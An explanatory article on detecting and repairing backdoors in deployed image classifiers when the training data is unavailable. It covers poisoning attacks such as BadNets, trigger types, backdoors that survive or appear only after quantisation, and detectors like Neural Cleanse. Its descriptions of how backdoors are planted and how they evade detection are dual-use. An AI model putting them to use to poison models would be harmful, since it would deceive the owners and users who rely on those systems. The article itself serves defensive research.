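# Defending deployed classifiers without their training data

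## When the training data cannot be checked

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop" or "speed limit" for a photograph of a road sign. It learns this from labelled examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can change what it learns. A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with these examples. The model gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. The training data is the obvious place to look for evidence of a backdoor. Post-training defence is for people who have only the finished model and must work out from it whether someone has tampered with it and what can be done about it.

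### Owners without the data

A defender may lack access to the training data for several reasons. *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest case, in which a company or government buys a model without "data rights", meaning that the contract gives it no access to the training set. The buyer can at least ask the vendor about the data, but people who maintain old systems often have nobody to ask. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) points out that critical infrastructure often runs on legacy classifiers whose training data may well be gone.

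The third owner is the user of a phone app that contains a classifier. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) argue in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* that one detection in this case can matter to many people, since everyone who installed the app has the same model. The fourth owner is a firm that downloads a general-purpose model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on examples of its own) and sells the result. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) call this a viable small business model in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The firm knows exactly what it added but little about what was already in the model.

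### How a backdoor gets in

The field's standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took an ordinary traffic-sign detector and 8,612 images of US signs, grouped into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and relabelled the copied stop signs as speed limits. Then they added the copies to the training set and trained the model without changing its architecture. The yellow square was the feature that the mislabelled images had in common, so a model that learned to react to it made fewer errors on the training set.

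The finished model read 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. Gu and his colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model called it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

In this example, the yellow square is the trigger. "Stop" is the source class, the true class of the altered inputs, and "speed limit" is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to output. Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class.

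The attacker does not need to control much of the data. Gu and colleagues reported success in an experiment on handwritten digits with poisoned images making up 10% of the training set. Yang and colleagues used a German dataset of 39,209 training images in 43 classes of traffic sign. They poisoned 0.1% of the images, about 39, with a patch of three by three pixels and reached an average attack success rate of 97.90%.

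A vendor can also sell a backdoored model without knowing it. Gu and colleagues imagined a dishonest trainer with full control of the process, but in the attacks that Yang and colleagues study, the attacker only adds examples to the training data. Developers gather that data from as many sources as they can, and any of those sources could be hostile.

### Why an accuracy test passes the model

A careful buyer tests a model on held-out examples before accepting it. The table shows what that test would have found for four backdoored sign classifiers. The first three results come from Gu and colleagues, and the last, from Yang and colleagues, is an average over ten models.

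| Signs and trigger | Clean accuracy, honest training | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| US, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| US, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| German, 3×3-pixel patch | 95.27% | 95.06% | 97.90% |

The difference in the last row comes to about 27 of the 12,630 German test images. The model with the flower backdoor scored slightly better than the honest one. To see why, write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an input whose true class is *y*, *T*(*x*) for the same input with the trigger added, *t* for the target class and *S* for the set of source classes. Then

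clean accuracy = P[ *f*(*x*) = *y* ]

attack success rate = P[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*, given that *y* is in *S* ]

An ordinary test set contains many *x* but no *T*(*x*), so it measures the first quantity and barely constrains the second. There is also too little poisoned data to spoil what the model learns from the rest.

One detail of the 2017 results hints at the poisoning. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a loss that the average partly hides. Comparing the two models class by class would have revealed the drop, but the owner has no model trained the same way without the poison. Without that comparison, 76.3% could just mean that speed-limit signs are hard to read.

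A backdoor can survive when a firm fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data. Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign model, which pick out visual features, and retrained the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, which have different classes. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, against 72.7% for one built the same way from a clean US model, so a customer choosing by accuracy would have preferred it. When the trigger was present, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. This effect is weaker than that of the original attack, and Gu and colleagues measured lost accuracy rather than how often the model gave a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

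### Triggers and targets

A sticker on a sign is only one kind of trigger. Four kinds come up constantly in tests of defences:

- A patch replaces a small block of pixels with the attacker's own, as the yellow square does.
- A blended trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the first; Li and colleagues use a Hello Kitty image at a strength of 15%.
- An additive trigger shifts pixel values by a tiny amount in a fixed pattern, for example a chessboard that changes brightness by 3 steps out of 255.
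- A warping trigger bends the image slightly, so that the change to the pixels differs from one picture to the next.

Patch and blended triggers share a formula. If *x* is the original image, *v* the attacker's pattern and *m* a mask over the image, the altered image is (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*v*, pixel by pixel. For a patch, *m* is 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere; for a blend, it is a fraction. An additive trigger is *x* + *u*, where *u* is very small and the result is clipped to keep pixel values within the valid range. Some triggers are easy to see but arouse no suspicion, such as a pair of glasses on a face or a bird in the sky, while others are invisible. An owner searching for a trigger does not know which of these forms it takes, and Li and colleagues stress that a digital attacker has countless others to choose from.

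Attacks also differ in which classes they involve. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger makes the model assign inputs from every other class to the target class. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target. In a one-to-one attack, the attacker picks a single source class. For example, the trigger may make the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs, while its predictions for warning signs are meant to stay the same. In practice, one-to-one triggers also affect classes other than the source. Yang and colleagues planted one-to-one patch backdoors in models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the models assigned 54.27% of triggered images from classes the attacker had not chosen to the target class. Researchers call this collateral damage.

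Both of these attacks normally rely on wrong labels, which a person checking the training set might spot. A clean-label attack avoids that risk by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaving their correct labels in place. It usually requires poisoning more of the data. On the German signs, Yang and colleagues had to poison 3.8% of the data for a clean-label attack, which reached a success rate of 86.63%. Clean accuracy was 84.26%, about eleven points below that of the clean models, a gap that might have put off a buyer. On CIFAR-10, however, the same kind of attack left clean accuracy about the same (91.77%, against 91.61% for clean models), so a good score is no evidence against clean-label poisoning either.

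### Before training, after training, at run time

A defender who acts before or during training has the most information to use. The classic approach is to train a model on the suspect data, then examine its activations (the outputs of units inside the network) for all images with a given label. Poisoned images tend to form a separate cluster because the model recognises them by the trigger rather than by what they depict. The defender removes them and retrains the model.

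Current work in this setting makes different assumptions about what the defender has. *SCR* (2026), which aims to identify poisoned samples, assumes full access to the training data, control over training and a small set of trusted examples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which aims to keep the model from learning the backdoor, assumes control over training but no additional samples. The four owners above can use neither method because they have no training images and no control over training.

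A defender who cannot check the training data can still examine the trained model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which studies language models, also distinguishes a defender who trains the model from a "model recipient" who receives it already trained and has access to its parameters. The recipient can test the model for a backdoor and change the weights to remove one.

The last opportunity to defend the model comes at run time, when the defender can screen each input as it arrives. In 2020, Xiang and colleagues wrote in both papers that they knew of no published defence of this kind against backdoors. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) lists two well-known ones. STRIP flags inputs on which the model's predictions have abnormally low entropy, which roughly means they are too confident. Februus finds the region of the image that looks responsible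 for the prediction and removes it. Unlike defences applied earlier, screening may identify the person trying to use the backdoor, but it has to work on every input for as long as the model is in service. An owner can combine it with a post-training defence.

### What a buyer can ask for

Government guidance now encourages buyers to seek assurances about training data by contract. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other American and allied agencies, advises organisations to consider requiring model providers to certify formally that their systems are free from known compromised data, and to be cautious about models without such assurances. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries and last updated in March 2026, tells buyers to prefer models with a bill of materials that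 lists the sources of the training data. In May 2026 the G7 countries' agencies agreed on what such a list should contain, including entries on a model's lineage, its training and the datasets involved. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the result as what one can reasonably expect, but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) states that none of the entries is mandatory. These measures give a buyer better questions to ask and somebody to hold responsible, but the buyer still does not have the data. A vendor whose data someone else poisoned can sign the certificate in good faith, because it covers only compromises that the vendor knows about. Hashes and digital signatures have a similar gap, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes, because they confirm that a file matches what the source published but do not reveal changes made before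 publication.

### What the post-training defender has to work with

Researchers who study post-training defence generally assume that the defender has the complete model, including its architecture and weights. This fits a buyer or the keeper of a legacy system well. It fits the phone user only if the classifier runs on the phone, since an app that sends pictures to a remote server doesn't give the user access to the weights. Researchers also assume that the defender has a clean set, a small collection of trusted and correctly labelled examples from every class, often as few as ten images per class. These need not come from the original training data. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis give the example of two separate databases of dog breeds. If the vendor trained on one, the defender can use the other.

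The defender has no training set, and so has never seen a poisoned example and does not know what the trigger looks like. There is also no clean reference model, and the defender lacks the data and, in many cases, the computing power to train one. Nor does the defender have a collection of similar models, some with backdoors and some without, from which to learn the difference. A research programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, allowed solutions to use such a collection, but Xiang and colleagues call that information unrealistic in practice. Finally, the defender does not know the source classes, the target class, or whether there was an attack at all. Most work assumes that any attack has a single target class. This assumption is restrictive but useful, because it makes a class that looks very different from the rest a reason for suspicion. Such a class does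 not prove an attack, since models that nobody attacked can have weaknesses that act much like a backdoor.

The defender wants to know whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which class is the target. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis recommend discarding a model found to have a backdoor and getting another from a more trustworthy source. A buyer may be able to do that, but the owner of a legacy system may have no replacement, and then it helps to know the target class. If the backdoor only ever produces "speed limit", the owner can keep trusting the model when it reports a stop sign or a warning, and have a person or a second system check the speed limits.

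## Collecting clean data and choosing which version of the model to test

The owner first decides whether to keep the model, replace it with a classifier from a trusted source, or train a new one. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, treat repair (changing the trained model to remove a backdoor while keeping its clean accuracy) as the fallback when no replacement is available. They also point out that an owner who already has a clean classifier for the same task can use it, perhaps after some fine-tuning. The owner then doesn't need to inspect the suspect model.

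Replacing the model also leaves less doubt than repairing it, because the owner can measure a repaired model's clean accuracy but not its attack success rate without the trigger. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, call this a significant risk in practice, since the methods they tested varied a great deal in how well they removed backdoors. But a replacement only helps if the owner has better reasons to trust it than the original. Another free download with unknown training data needs the same tests as the first.

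Training a new model makes sense when the owner has enough trusted data to reach an acceptable accuracy. Research on repair generally assumes the owner doesn't. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the owner's clean data as too little to train a model from scratch. This assumption is worth checking, because the new model only has to match the repaired one, which is often less accurate than the original. A firm with years of hand-checked sign photographs may find that a new model does just as well, and then repair is pointless. Repair is for an owner who has a few hundred or a few thousand good images, no replacement model, and a system that has to keep running.

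### What belongs in the clean set

The images should come from a source the attacker is unlikely to have tampered with. Photographs the owner took are ideal. Images scraped from the web are riskier, because the vendor may have scraped the same sites and collected poisoned training images there.

Someone also has to verify the labels, but careful checking does not make up for a bad source. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and automated tools pick clean images out of a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10. People were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels but still missed many. When the attacker altered the images slightly and left the labels correct, people did about as well as random selection.

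Every class needs examples. Most detectors compute a number for each class, the detection statistic, and look for an outlier. If a detector needs images to compute this statistic, it can't test a class that has none, and that class could be the target class. The number of images needed therefore grows with the number of classes. Ten per class comes to 100 images for CIFAR-10, 430 for the German traffic signs and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

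Finally, the images should resemble what the model sees in service. For a sign classifier, that means similar cameras, weather, distances and cropping.

### How much data the methods use

Detection usually takes much less data than repair. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, most detectors used ten clean images per class or fewer, and a method called L-RED has worked with two. MM-BD, Wang and colleagues' own detector, uses none. One exception in Wang and colleagues' comparison, a detector that has to train its own example models, used 10,000 clean images. More data does not guarantee a better detector. The detector that used the most images in Yang and colleagues' tests, 250 per class, flagged every healthy CIFAR-10 model as backdoored.

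For repair, Wang and colleagues gave two older methods 500 images per class and a third 250, equal to 10% and 5% of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class. Wei and colleagues also used 5%, which they describe as in line with earlier studies. Zeng and colleagues write that less than 1% can be enough. Wang and colleagues' own method used 20 images per class, or 0.4%, and it still worked fairly well with ten in a further test on three kinds of attack.

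Fine-tuning needs more clean data than a detector that searches for a trigger. The detector does not change the model, so it needs only enough images to show that one pattern works as a trigger on many of them. Fine-tuning can change millions of weights, and only the clean data preserves the model's ordinary behaviour during those changes.

### Dividing 50 images per class

Suppose the owner of a ten-class model has 50 clean images per class, 500 in all. The owner should divide them before using any, because a repaired model's accuracy on the images used to repair it is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. One reasonable division is:

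| Purpose | Images per class | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 100 |
| Repair: changing the model | 15 | 150 |
| Repair: choosing settings | 5 | 50 |
| Final check | 20 | 200 |

Ten images per class is enough for many detectors. If the owner keeps these images out of the repair, they can also use them to rerun the detector afterwards. The repair gets only 20 images per class, the smaller amount in Wang and colleagues' main test of their own method. Five of those 20 go to choosing settings, such as when to stop pruning (removing units from the network). Dunnett and colleagues warn that holding images back for this purpose can make a shortage of repair data worse. The held-back images also help only with clean accuracy, since the owner cannot see which setting removes the backdoor best.

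The final check uses 200 images because small samples give imprecise results. If the true accuracy is *p* and the owner tests *n* images, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 200, this is 2.1 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually fall within about four points of the true one. Running the original and repaired models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because the owner can look only at the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Results for single classes are less precise. With 20 images per class, the 12-point drop on speed-limit signs in the bomb-trigger experiment would be a difference of two or three images.

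If the detector finds nothing and the owner decides against repair, the images set aside for repair can be added to the final check. The check would then use 400 images, and its standard error would fall to 1.5 points.

### When the clean set is small, shifted or contaminated

Repairing a model with too few clean images can leave the backdoor working or lower clean accuracy, and fine-tuning then lowers it more than most pruning methods do. Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 repair methods with 2, 10 and 100 images per class. ANP, one of the better pruning methods, kept clean accuracy steady with fewer images, but the typical attack success rate after repair rose. Wang and colleagues tested their own method on a single-colour patch with one source class. The attack success rate after repair averaged 12.2% with 20 images per class and 1.2% with 500.

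Wei and colleagues tested repairing a backdoored model with clean images that differ from its training data. They set aside 5% of CIFAR-10, trained a model with a patch backdoor on the rest, and repaired it with four kinds of clean images: the reserved ones, images with altered brightness, synthetic images from a generative model, and ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with NPD, which adds a small filtering layer to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged.

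| Clean images | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: attack success | NPD: clean accuracy | NPD: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.72% | 1.90% | 87.85% | 0.20% |
| Altered brightness | 88.23% | 1.57% | 87.58% | 0.38% |
| Synthetic | 86.19% | 3.23% | 87.30% | 1.00% |
| External photographs | 76.42% | 1.67% | 84.33% | 0.11% |

Brightness hardly mattered, but fine-tuning on photographs from another collection lowered accuracy by 12 points. The backdoor was almost gone in every case, so a poor match in these tests mainly hurt accuracy. Unfamiliar images can even help remove a backdoor. Against a blended trigger, fine-tuning on clean images from the model's own training set did not work well, and images the model had not seen worked better.

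Wei and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which is to adjust each image slightly before the repair so that the suspect model becomes more confident in the image's correct class. When the model was fine-tuned on the external photographs, this raised its accuracy from 76.42% to 85.06%. On Tiny ImageNet, where another fine-tuning method used synthetic images, the adjustment raised clean accuracy from 15.39% to only 39.62%. Synthetic images are therefore a risky choice for a model with many classes.

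Contaminated data can do more harm than poorly matched data because it can preserve the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues tested two repair methods, each with 1,000 images, on a backdoored model that classifies German traffic signs. I-BAU, which fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled images with simulated triggers, cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to 12.58%. When eight of the 1,000 images were poisoned, the rate after repair was 81.82%. For the repair method that comes with the detector Neural Cleanse, the rate after repair rose from 18.83% to 62.67% when 30 images were poisoned. The poisoned images pair the real trigger with the attacker's label, so fine-tuning on them teaches the model the backdoor again.

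In this study, only I-BAU failed with less than 1% of the trusted examples poisoned. Two detection methods failed at exactly 1%, the Neural Cleanse repair was run with 3% poisoned images, and a method for training on noisy labels lost nine points of accuracy at 20%. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training sets, therefore overstates the results when it cites the study as showing that five defences collapse below 1%. Still, a small share can be only a few images, since 0.8% of a clean set of 500 is four images.

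*SAGE* also recommends keeping any poisoned examples that turn up and labelling them as poisoned. This is good advice for the owner of a suspect model too, because a poisoned image may contain the trigger, which the owner can use to measure the attack success rate directly.

### How quantisation changes the model

The owner also has to decide which version of the model to test. Developers usually train classifiers with 32-bit weights, known as full precision, but phones and low-cost servers often run a quantised version, with the weights stored at lower precision to save memory and time. Eight bits allow 256 different values and four bits allow 16. For a weight *w* and *b* bits, a common rule is

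*Q*(*w*) = *s* · clamp( round(*w*/*s*), −2^(*b*−1), 2^(*b*−1) − 1 ), where *s* = max|*w*| / (2^(*b*−1) − 1)

Here *s* is the size of one step, "round" picks the nearest whole number of steps, and "clamp" keeps that number within the available range. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step at 8 bits is 0.635/127 = 0.005, and a weight of 0.1234 is rounded to 25 steps, or 0.125. At 4 bits the step is 0.635/7, or about 0.091, and the same weight is rounded to one step. Eight-bit rounding usually has little effect on accuracy, so an owner might expect it to have little effect on a backdoor test too.

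Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, checked this with one attack, a white 3×3-pixel square in the corner of the image. They poisoned 10% of the training data and trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on the German signs. Then they ran five defences on each model at 32, 8 and 4 bits.

| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Defences that found the backdoor |
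|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Neural Cleanse |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | None |
| German signs | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Neural Cleanse |
| German signs | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | None |
| German signs | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Neural Cleanse |

Pandey and Ye summarise this as a fall in the detection rate from 20% at full precision to 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoor kept working more than 99% of the time. The 20% is two detections out of ten, both by Neural Cleanse. The other four defences found nothing even at full precision.

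Pandey and Ye suggest that those four needed more tuning, but a simpler explanation for three of the failures is that the test gave the defences only the model and clean images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data, and STRIP looks for triggered inputs at run time. The fourth, Fine-Pruning, is a repair method that Pandey and Ye turned into a detector by counting units that stay inactive on clean images. The experiment in effect tests only Neural Cleanse, on two models with one easy trigger, and it can't measure a false-alarm rate because both models had backdoors.

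Neural Cleanse failed, but its results differed between the two versions of the model. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class, and it treats an unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the patch for the target class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit model, the patches for all classes had the same size, 27.9, so there was no outlier.

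### Why rounding blocks the search

Neural Cleanse improves its patch in small steps. At each step it computes a gradient, which describes how the model's scores would change if each pixel changed slightly. Suppose the network computes an activation *a*(*x*) from the input *x*, rounds it to *r*(*a*), and uses the result to compute a score *g*. By the chain rule,

d*g*/d*x* = (d*g*/d*r*) · *r*′(*a*) · *a*′(*x*)

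A rounding function is shaped like a staircase, so its slope *r*′ is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. The whole product is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the search has no direction to follow. In *TRGE*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) identify this as the main reason that trigger reconstruction (searching for the input change that would act as a trigger) fails on quantised models. It would also explain the identical patch sizes. Neural Cleanse's penalty shrinks the patch, and if nothing else guides the search, the patch shrinks the same way for every class.

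Rounding the weights alone does not cause this problem, because the weights stay fixed while the search changes the input. The 4-bit results fit this account. In those tests, Pandey and Ye rounded only the weights and ran the model at full precision, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the German-sign model. It missed the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 model, but 4-bit rounding had ruined that model. At 8 bits, by contrast, the software also rounded activations as the model ran.

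An owner can replace the missing slope with an estimate, as Xie and colleagues do; they report that this detects backdoors in quantised models on three datasets. Alternatively, the owner can copy the rounded weights into an ordinary full-precision network and search that network, much as in the 4-bit test. The copy does not round activations as the deployed model does, so it only approximates that model.

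### Backdoors that appear after compression

Although quantisation makes detection harder, testing only the full-precision model is not enough, because an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that has no effect until the owner quantises the model. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, showed that this works with standard tools for putting models on phones, and that such a model can pass inspection before conversion. Adding images to a training set is not enough to carry out this attack, so it is mainly a danger when the vendor, or someone the vendor hired to train the model, is dishonest.

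Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, tested three attacks of this kind. On CIFAR-10, all three succeeded more than 99% of the time after ordinary 8-bit quantisation, with clean accuracy between 85% and 92%. Watching for odd behaviour after quantisation, as Pandey and Ye recommend, might therefore reveal little until someone uses the trigger. Repairing the full-precision model before quantisation was also unreliable. Fine-tuning it on clean data equal to 5% of the training set cut the 8-bit success rate to about 3% or less for two attacks but left the third at 98.97%.

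Their own defence changes the quantisation step by choosing whether to round each weight up or down, rather than always rounding to the nearest value. It favours changing the rounding direction of weights with the largest rounding errors, while keeping each layer's output close to the original. It needs only unlabelled clean images, equal in number to 1% of the training set, and it brought the success rates of all three attacks below 3% on CIFAR-10 at both 8 and 4 bits. It is designed for backdoors that depend on rounding, so an owner who uses it still has to look for ordinary backdoors.

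The owner should test both the full-precision model and the quantised one. The full-precision model comes first, because gradient searches work on it and an ordinary backdoor is already active in it. After making any repairs to this version, the owner should quantise it with the settings planned for deployment, test the result for a backdoor, and run the final check on the quantised model with the images reserved for that purpose. If the owner ships both an 8-bit and a 4-bit model, each needs its own test, since they round the weights differently. A buyer who has received only a quantised model should ask the vendor for the full-precision original.

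## Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

A backdoor trigger has to work on many different images. In a classifier without a backdoor, a tiny change is often enough to make the model misread one photograph, but the same change usually doesn't work on another. A single change that makes the model read nearly all photographs of other signs as "speed limit" normally has to be much larger. An attacker who plants a backdoor trains the model so that a small change is enough. The owner can therefore search, for each class, for the smallest single change that moves images from other classes into it, and suspect any class for which that change is unusually small.

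Write *δ*ₜ for the size of the smallest common change that makes the model assign images from the other classes to class *t*, and |*T*| for the size of the attacker's trigger. If *t* is the target class, then

*δ*ₜ ≤ |*T*| ≪ *δ*ᵢ for every other class *i*

The first inequality holds whenever the trigger works on all the other classes, because the trigger is then a common change that reaches class *t*. The second is an assumption. Attackers want inconspicuous triggers, so a trigger should be small compared with the change a healthy class requires.

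The search does not have to find the attacker's exact trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers the IARPA research programme, notes that a backdoored model's output often changes little when an input containing the trigger is altered slightly. Triggers similar to the attacker's therefore tend to work too, which helps a search that improves its guess in small steps.

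### Neural Cleanse, step by step

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this idea into a detector that later studies still use as a baseline. The detector applies a possible trigger to a clean image *x* with the patch formula, (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*v*. The pattern *v* has a value for each colour of each pixel, and the mask *m* has one value per pixel. A real patch uses only mask values of 0 and 1, but the search allows values in between so it can adjust the mask gradually.

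Let *p*ₜ(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to class *t* for input *x*. For each candidate target class *t*, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average over clean images of [ −log *p*ₜ((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*v*) ] + *λ*·|*m*|

The first term is large when the model doesn't classify the altered images as class *t*. In the second term, |*m*| is the mask norm, the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight *λ* sets the penalty for a larger mask. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the mask shrinks while the pattern still makes the model classify more than 99% of the clean images as class *t*.

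The owner repeats the search for every class and gets one mask norm for each, so a model that recognizes 43 kinds of traffic sign takes 43 searches. The owner then needs a rule for deciding whether any norm is small enough to suggest a backdoor.

### Which mask is too small?

Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Suppose a ten-class model gives the mask norms 62, 58, 65, 60, 55, 70, 63, 57, 61 and 12. The median is 60.5. The distances from the median are 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 0.5, 5.5, 9.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 48.5, and the median of these distances, the MAD, is 3. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 4.45, which is comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed norms. Each class's score is its distance from the median divided by 4.45. The last class scores 48.5/4.45 = 10.9, far above the threshold of 2, so the detector reports it as the target class.

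The class with norm 70 scores 2.1, which is also above the threshold. The detector does not flag it because a large norm means the class is hard to reach, and only unusually small norms suggest a backdoor.

The median and the MAD barely change when one value is extreme. A standard deviation would work badly here because the outlier inflates it. In this example, the last class would be only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and with ten values no class can be more than 2.85 away.

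The threshold of 2 is lenient, however. If healthy norms followed a normal distribution, each class would have a 2.3% chance of scoring above 2 on the low side. A healthy model would then have about a 21% chance of at least one such score with ten independent classes, and about 63% with 43. Real norms need not follow this distribution, but Neural Cleanse does raise false alarms on healthy models. In a backdoored model, the owner may also have trouble telling which class is the target. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged the target class along with 23 healthy ones.

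### What Neural Cleanse finds

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The target class scored above 3 in all six, and no class reached 2 in the matching clean models. The researchers ran the searches on the models' training images, which a post-training defender doesn't have, but reported that test images work about as well. Six years later, Pandey and Ye tested the method and it still found a simple white patch in both full-precision models.

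The reconstructed trigger is often close to the real one. On the German signs, the attacker's trigger was a white 4×4-pixel square with a mask norm of 16, and the reconstruction was in the same corner with a norm of 14.71. In two face models that other researchers had backdoored by a different method, the reconstructions were in the wrong place and much too small. In one case, the reconstruction's norm was 311, while the real trigger's was 3,481. Even so, all the reconstructed triggers in the study succeeded more than 97.5% of the time. The search finds a small trigger that activates the backdoor, which may differ from the attacker's, and an owner who uses it to repair the model has to allow for that difference.

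Larger triggers are harder to detect because the target class's mask is closer in size to those of healthy classes. On the German signs, Neural Cleanse could no longer distinguish the target class when the square trigger was larger than 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how much an image must change before the model assigns it to a healthy class. In the model that recognizes 1,283 faces, Neural Cleanse detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image.

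The computing time grows with the number of classes. Each search on that face model took 14.6 seconds, and all of them together took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones for comparison.

### A search for every pair of classes

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on images from every other class. If the attacker designed the trigger for images from only one class, a pattern that works on every class may need to be much larger than the trigger, so the target class may look normal. Xiang and colleagues avoid this assumption by searching for a trigger separately for each ordered pair of source and target classes. A model with *K* classes has *K*(*K* − 1) such pairs, which is 90 for CIFAR-10.

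For source class *s* and target class *t*, the method looks for the smallest additive change *v* that makes the model assign at least a share *π* (usually 0.8) of the clean images from *s* to *t*. The search starts at *v* = 0, adjusts *v* in small steps to raise the average *p*ₜ, and stops as soon as 80% of the images switch. It needs no penalty on the size of *v*, because a change that grows from zero and stops early tends to stay small.

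Each pair then gets the detection statistic *r* = 1/‖*v*‖, where ‖*v*‖ is the size of the change, so the most suspicious pair has the largest *r*. To judge whether that value is too large, Xiang and colleagues estimate how *r* behaves for healthy pairs:

1. They set aside the *K* − 1 largest values. A single target class can be involved in at most *K* − 1 pairs, so the rest should be healthy.
2. They fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the remaining (*K* − 1)² values. The fit allows for the fact that all these values are below a cut-off, since some of the values set aside may be healthy too.
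3. They compute how likely a healthy model would be to produce a maximum at least as large as the one observed.

If *G*(*r*) is the fitted probability that one healthy pair has a value of at most *r*, the last step gives the p-value

*p* = 1 − *G*(*r*_max)^(*K*(*K* − 1))

The exponent accounts for the owner testing the largest of 90 numbers, which is often high by chance. With a threshold of 0.05, the test flags a value only if a single healthy pair would exceed it less than 0.06% of the time. The test becomes stricter as the number of classes grows, unlike a fixed cutoff score of 2. The formula treats the pairs as independent, which is only an approximation because they all belong to the same network.

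When Xiang and colleagues fitted the curve to all 90 values instead of setting aside the largest, the attack's own values made large numbers look normal, and detection rates fell from 92–100% to 44–52%.

They compared their pairwise search with Neural Cleanse on four sets of 25 CIFAR-10 models, using 100 clean images per class. With a trigger that slightly changed four pixels and a single source class, the pairwise search caught 92% of the attacks and Neural Cleanse caught 36%. With a faint chessboard trigger and a single source class, the figures were 92% and 16%. When the chessboard attack used all nine other classes as sources, both methods caught every attack. Neural Cleanse could therefore detect the chessboard, although it was designed for visible patches, and its low detection rate in the previous test was due to the single source class. The pairwise search raised no false alarms on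 25 clean models.

The search also detected all 25 attacks that used a chessboard trigger six times as strong, which is about as large as the changes needed for healthy pairs. A backdoor planted with a large trigger can still be activated by a much smaller change. In these models, the smallest change that activated the backdoor had an average size of 0.10, against 1.24 for healthy pairs.

Some pairs of classes are naturally close even without a backdoor. If the model already mistakes many cars for trucks, it takes a smaller change to bring the share of cars classified as trucks to 80%, and the pair may look like a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating the size of change that would produce the existing confusion and adding it to the measured size. The correction does not help when two classes are very similar but the model rarely confuses them, and they leave that case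 open.

### L-RED and very small clean sets

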